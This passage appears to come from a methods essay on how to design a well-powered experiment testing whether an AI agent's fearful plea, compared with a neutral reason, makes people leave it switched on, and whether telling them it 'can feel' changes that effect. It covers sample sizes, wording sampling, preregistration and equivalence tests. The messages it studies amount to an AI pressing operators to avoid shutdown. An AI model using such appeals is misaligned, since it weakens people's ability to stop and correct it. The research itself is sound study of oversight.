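The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square of their sum is 7.849 before rounding. If 30% of people leave the agent on after the fearful message and 22% after the neutral reason, the calculation is:

0.30 × 0.70 + 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.3816

n = 7.849 × 0.3816 / 0.08² ≈ 468

The comparison therefore needs 936 people in all. With 43 per group, the power would be only 13%.

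An 8-point difference is a reasonable size to plan for because it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09, close to the typical effect in past studies of message design. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies and found a median average effect of about 0.10 across 30 kinds of message variation, such as telling a story or not.

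Δ is harder to estimate because it combines four percentages, each with its own sampling error. Suppose fear adds 8 points under the "can feel" briefing and nothing under the other, so the four percentages are 30, 22, 22 and 22. Then:

0.2100 + 3 × 0.1716 = 0.7248

n = 7.849 × 0.7248 / 0.08² ≈ 889

That makes 3,556 people in the four groups. With only 468 people in each, the chance of detecting Δ would be about 53%.

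A post on Data Colada gives a way to check this result. A study that tests whether some condition removes an effect needs at least twice as many people per group as a study that tests the effect alone. Here the ratio is 1.9, slightly below two because percentages near 22 vary less than percentages near 30. If the condition removes only 70% of the effect, the study needs four times as many people per group as a study that tests the effect alone.

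*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) gives a more alarming figure, but for a different case, in which the interaction is half as large as the average effect. The estimate of the interaction has twice the standard error and is half the size, so the sample must grow by a factor of 4². All these rules agree with the formula when the neutral reason keeps 22% of people from stopping the agent:

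| Effect of fear if it "can feel" | Effect of fear if it "cannot feel" | Δ | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 0 points | 8 points | 889 |
| 8 points | 2.4 points | 5.6 points | about 1,850 |
| 10 points | 6 points | 4 points | about 3,740 |

Psychologists often test interactions with far fewer people than they need. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 recent studies in influential journals and found that their median power to detect an interaction of typical size was 18%. Pauketat and colleagues doubled their sample for this reason. With 741 people, the interaction between autonomy and sentience in their main measure of moral concern was not significant (p = 0.100), but with 1,451 it was (p = 0.003).

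Even 889 people per group could be too few, because the calculation assumes that everyone believes the briefing. Suppose the briefing raises the share of people who think the agent can feel from 20% to 70%, and fear adds 8 points only among people who think so. Δ then falls to 4 points, and the study needs about 3,550 people per group. The study would probably need even more if the briefings gave only honest arguments on each side. A pilot study should measure how much the briefing changes beliefs before the researcher pays for the main study.

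The pilot should also show what share of people leave the agent on. A written rule and a bonus may push that share well below 22%. If fear raised it only from 5% to 8%, and only under the "can feel" briefing, the study would need about 1,880 people per group.

The smaller groups have 300 people each. That is enough for an 80% chance of detecting that a firmer order changes the share who leave the agent on by about 5 points, averaged over the two messages. It is probably not enough to detect that a firmer order changes the effect of fear, unless that change is at least 11 points.

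### Using more than one wording

Researchers usually think that using a single sentence for each message limits how far a result generalises. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, emphasise that it also threatens construct validity, because the sentence may not represent what the researcher thinks it does.

The study should therefore use many pairs of messages. The two messages in each pair give the same warning, one neutrally and one with fear, and both appear under each briefing. One pair could be about restarting and another about unsaved orders. Each participant reads only one message. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) recommends using the same materials in every condition where possible. Doing so here would largely cancel out differences in how worrying the warnings are.

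The analysis should treat wording as a random factor, meaning that the chosen wordings are a sample from all those the researcher could have used. Judd and colleagues show that with too few materials, statistical power levels off below 100% however many people take part. They mention a research field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets to judge.

To see the effect on this study, suppose that Δ averages 8 points but varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 4 points (an invented figure). With *k* pairs and *n* people per group, the variance of the estimate is roughly:

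0.7248 / n + 0.04² / k

| Pairs of messages | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | No number is enough |
| 5 | about 1,460 |
| 10 | about 1,110 |
| 20 | about 990 |

With one pair of messages, power would never exceed about 52%. Twenty pairs and 1,000 people per group would be enough, with 50 people reading each message under each briefing.

Simonsohn (2025) argues in *Stimulus Plots* that five to ten materials, rather than the dozens usually advised, can be more than enough if researchers choose them so that any effect has the intended cause, and that the results for each one matter more than the average. One example is an experiment with 20 pairs of stories about revealing someone's secret misdeed. On average, people found revealing it more acceptable when the misdeed was intentional, but nearly half of the pairs showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a pair about a man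 who cut himself either on purpose or while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspects that readers wanted to get him help rather than punish him.

A fearful message could mislead researchers in the same way if it happened to be funny or to suggest a serious fault. Results for each pair would help reveal this, but with 50 people per message, the estimated effect of fear for one pair under one briefing would have a standard error of nearly 9 points. Using ten pairs with 111 people per message would reduce that to about 6 points but require about 440 more participants. Ten pairs would make an odd message easier to find, but twenty seem preferable because they give a better estimate of the average, and Δ is the main question here.

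Researchers should also choose the pairs systematically. According to *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, psychologists usually select their materials without a documented method, which makes confounds likely. The paper's "Mix-and-Match" procedure divides the possible materials into categories and samples from each in a way that others can reproduce. For this study, researchers could group the pairs by what might go wrong (a failed restart, a lost order, a late delivery) and by how formal the messages sound.

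A separate group should then rate the messages to check that the two versions in each pair differ mainly in fear. The briefings need similar testing. Pauketat and colleagues, for example, ran three pilot studies with 374 people in total, who explained what autonomy and sentience meant to them, ranked the capacities that belong to each, and tried out the descriptions.

### Checks after the decision

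The main study also needs to ask people how much they thought the agent could feel, how sorry they felt for it, how risky stopping it seemed, and what they thought the researchers expected. These questions should come after the decision, because asking them earlier could cause the side effects that Hauser and colleagues warn about. The answers can show whether the briefing changed average beliefs, but not whether a particular person left the agent on because of her belief.

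Questions about what the briefing said are less risky. *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, a replication study, asked participants what had happened to the animal in the story they had read. It cites evidence that factual checks like this can make people more attentive without weakening the effect, but it still asked the question only after participants had rated the animals' minds. A switch-off study could follow the same order, with the decision first, then the ratings, then the factual question.

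People who answer the factual question wrongly should stay in the main analysis. In the first Corion experiment, 14 people who read that Corion was autonomous failed the attention check, compared with 6 who read that it was not. That gap could be due to chance, but excluding people who fail such a check can make the groups less comparable.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

With 18 groups, a researcher could find a significant difference somewhere even if no message had any effect. Preregistration, which *Crisis Ahead?* recommends for studies that test hypotheses, means publishing the hypotheses, sample size and analysis before collecting data. The Data Colada post suggests that many published interactions are afterthoughts, and gives a hypothetical example of a researcher who gets p = 0.14, splits the sample by the age of the participants' fathers and reports p = 0.048.

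The preregistration should name Δ as the main estimand, with everything else secondary. It should also include the messages, the 60-second limit, the rules for excluding data and the table of result patterns, so the researcher can't decide afterwards that a surprising pattern was evidence for a favourite explanation.

Full reporting matters too. *Towards Improved Replicability of Human Studies in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bagchi, Holthaus and colleagues) proposes a standard appendix for details that papers often leave out. A table showing the number of participants at each stage from recruitment to analysis would catch some errors. In the largest Corion experiment, the exclusions listed in the paper would leave 1,351 people, but the researchers analysed 1,451. This is most likely a typing error, since the figures add up if one group lost 14 people rather than 114.

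### When the result is zero

If fear works through habit, Δ should be close to zero. To show this, the researcher needs an equivalence test, not just a non-significant result. The test checks whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter.

Suppose she decides in advance that a Δ of 8 points or more in either direction would matter. She then tests whether Δ is significantly below +8 and significantly above −8, each at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for Δ lies entirely between −8 and +8.

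If fear adds 8 points under both briefings, the true Δ is zero. With 1,000 people per group, the standard error of the estimate is about 2.8 points, so the 90% interval extends about 4.5 points each way. An estimate of 1 point would have an interval from −3.5 to 5.5, which would rule out a difference of 8 points but not one of 5. When the true Δ is zero, the study has about a 79% chance of ruling out a difference of 8 points in either direction. For an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of 5 points, it would need about 2,600 people per group. These figures leave out the variation between wordings, which would raise the required sample size.

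### Versions for small laboratories

A laboratory that can't afford to recruit 8,200 participants could start by comparing the neutral reason with the fearful message under the "can feel" briefing. That comparison needs 936 people, or slightly more to allow for differences between wordings. If an equivalence test showed that fear had no important effect even under that briefing, there would be little reason to run the larger study.

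If fear did have an effect, the laboratory would have to run all four main groups together, because participants tested later under the "cannot feel" briefing might differ from the first ones. A significant effect under one briefing and a non-significant effect under the other would not show that the briefing changed the effect. Effects of 8 and 6 points could fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold even though they hardly differ.

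*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* describes three ways to gain power without recruiting more people. The first, preregistering a one-sided test, would reduce the required sample from 889 to about 700 per group. But that test could not detect a negative Δ, which might occur if people found a sentient machine threatening.

Another option is to have each participant decide under several conditions. In this study, though, only the first message would come as a surprise, and participants could more easily guess its purpose.

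The third is to preregister a contrast that compares people who read both the fearful message and the "can feel" briefing with the average of the other three groups. If fear worked only under that briefing, 328 people per group would be enough. But if fear added 8 points under both briefings, the contrast would still average about 5 points and would be significant in nearly half of such studies. A researcher who relied on this contrast alone could mistake habit for belief in the machine's feelings.

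A laboratory with one robot could run a useful study with 129 people, comparing silence, a bare request and a full plea in groups of 43. If 2% of people left the robot on after silence and 20% did after the request, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could not measure the effect of fear unless that effect was very large. To compare the fearful message with the neutral reason, eleven laboratories could pool results from 86 people each. *Crisis Ahead?* recommends this kind of cooperation.

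### Cost and realism

Cost is an obvious objection to the full study. Participants would receive at most $32,800, including $16,000 for the four main groups, and the recruitment website's fees would be extra. The 936-person version would cost at most $3,744. Recruiting this way is practical, since De Freitas and colleagues ran their farewell experiment with more than 1,100 people on a single day in May 2025, paying each person $3. A test of fear with 86 people would cost $344, but it would miss a real 8-point effect about seven times out of eight.

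The objection that the task is artificial is harder to answer. We can't use a Δ of 8 points online to predict the Δ in a control room. Horstmann and colleagues suggested repeating their experiment in homes or workplaces, because their participants probably knew someone was observing them.

But some parts of the task are realistic. Many operators supervise software through a screen, follow written rules and read the system's messages as text. A company could give its staff the "cannot feel" briefing during training. Δ then estimates how much more that briefing would weaken a fearful message than a neutral one, compared with a briefing that the system can feel. Operators who have read neither briefing might respond differently, so a company considering this training would need to compare it with its current instructions.

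Companies could make that comparison during shutdown drills, but even one with 200 operators would have only 100 in each group. In a simple two-group comparison, that gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 17 points, so several companies would need to combine their results to detect a smaller one.
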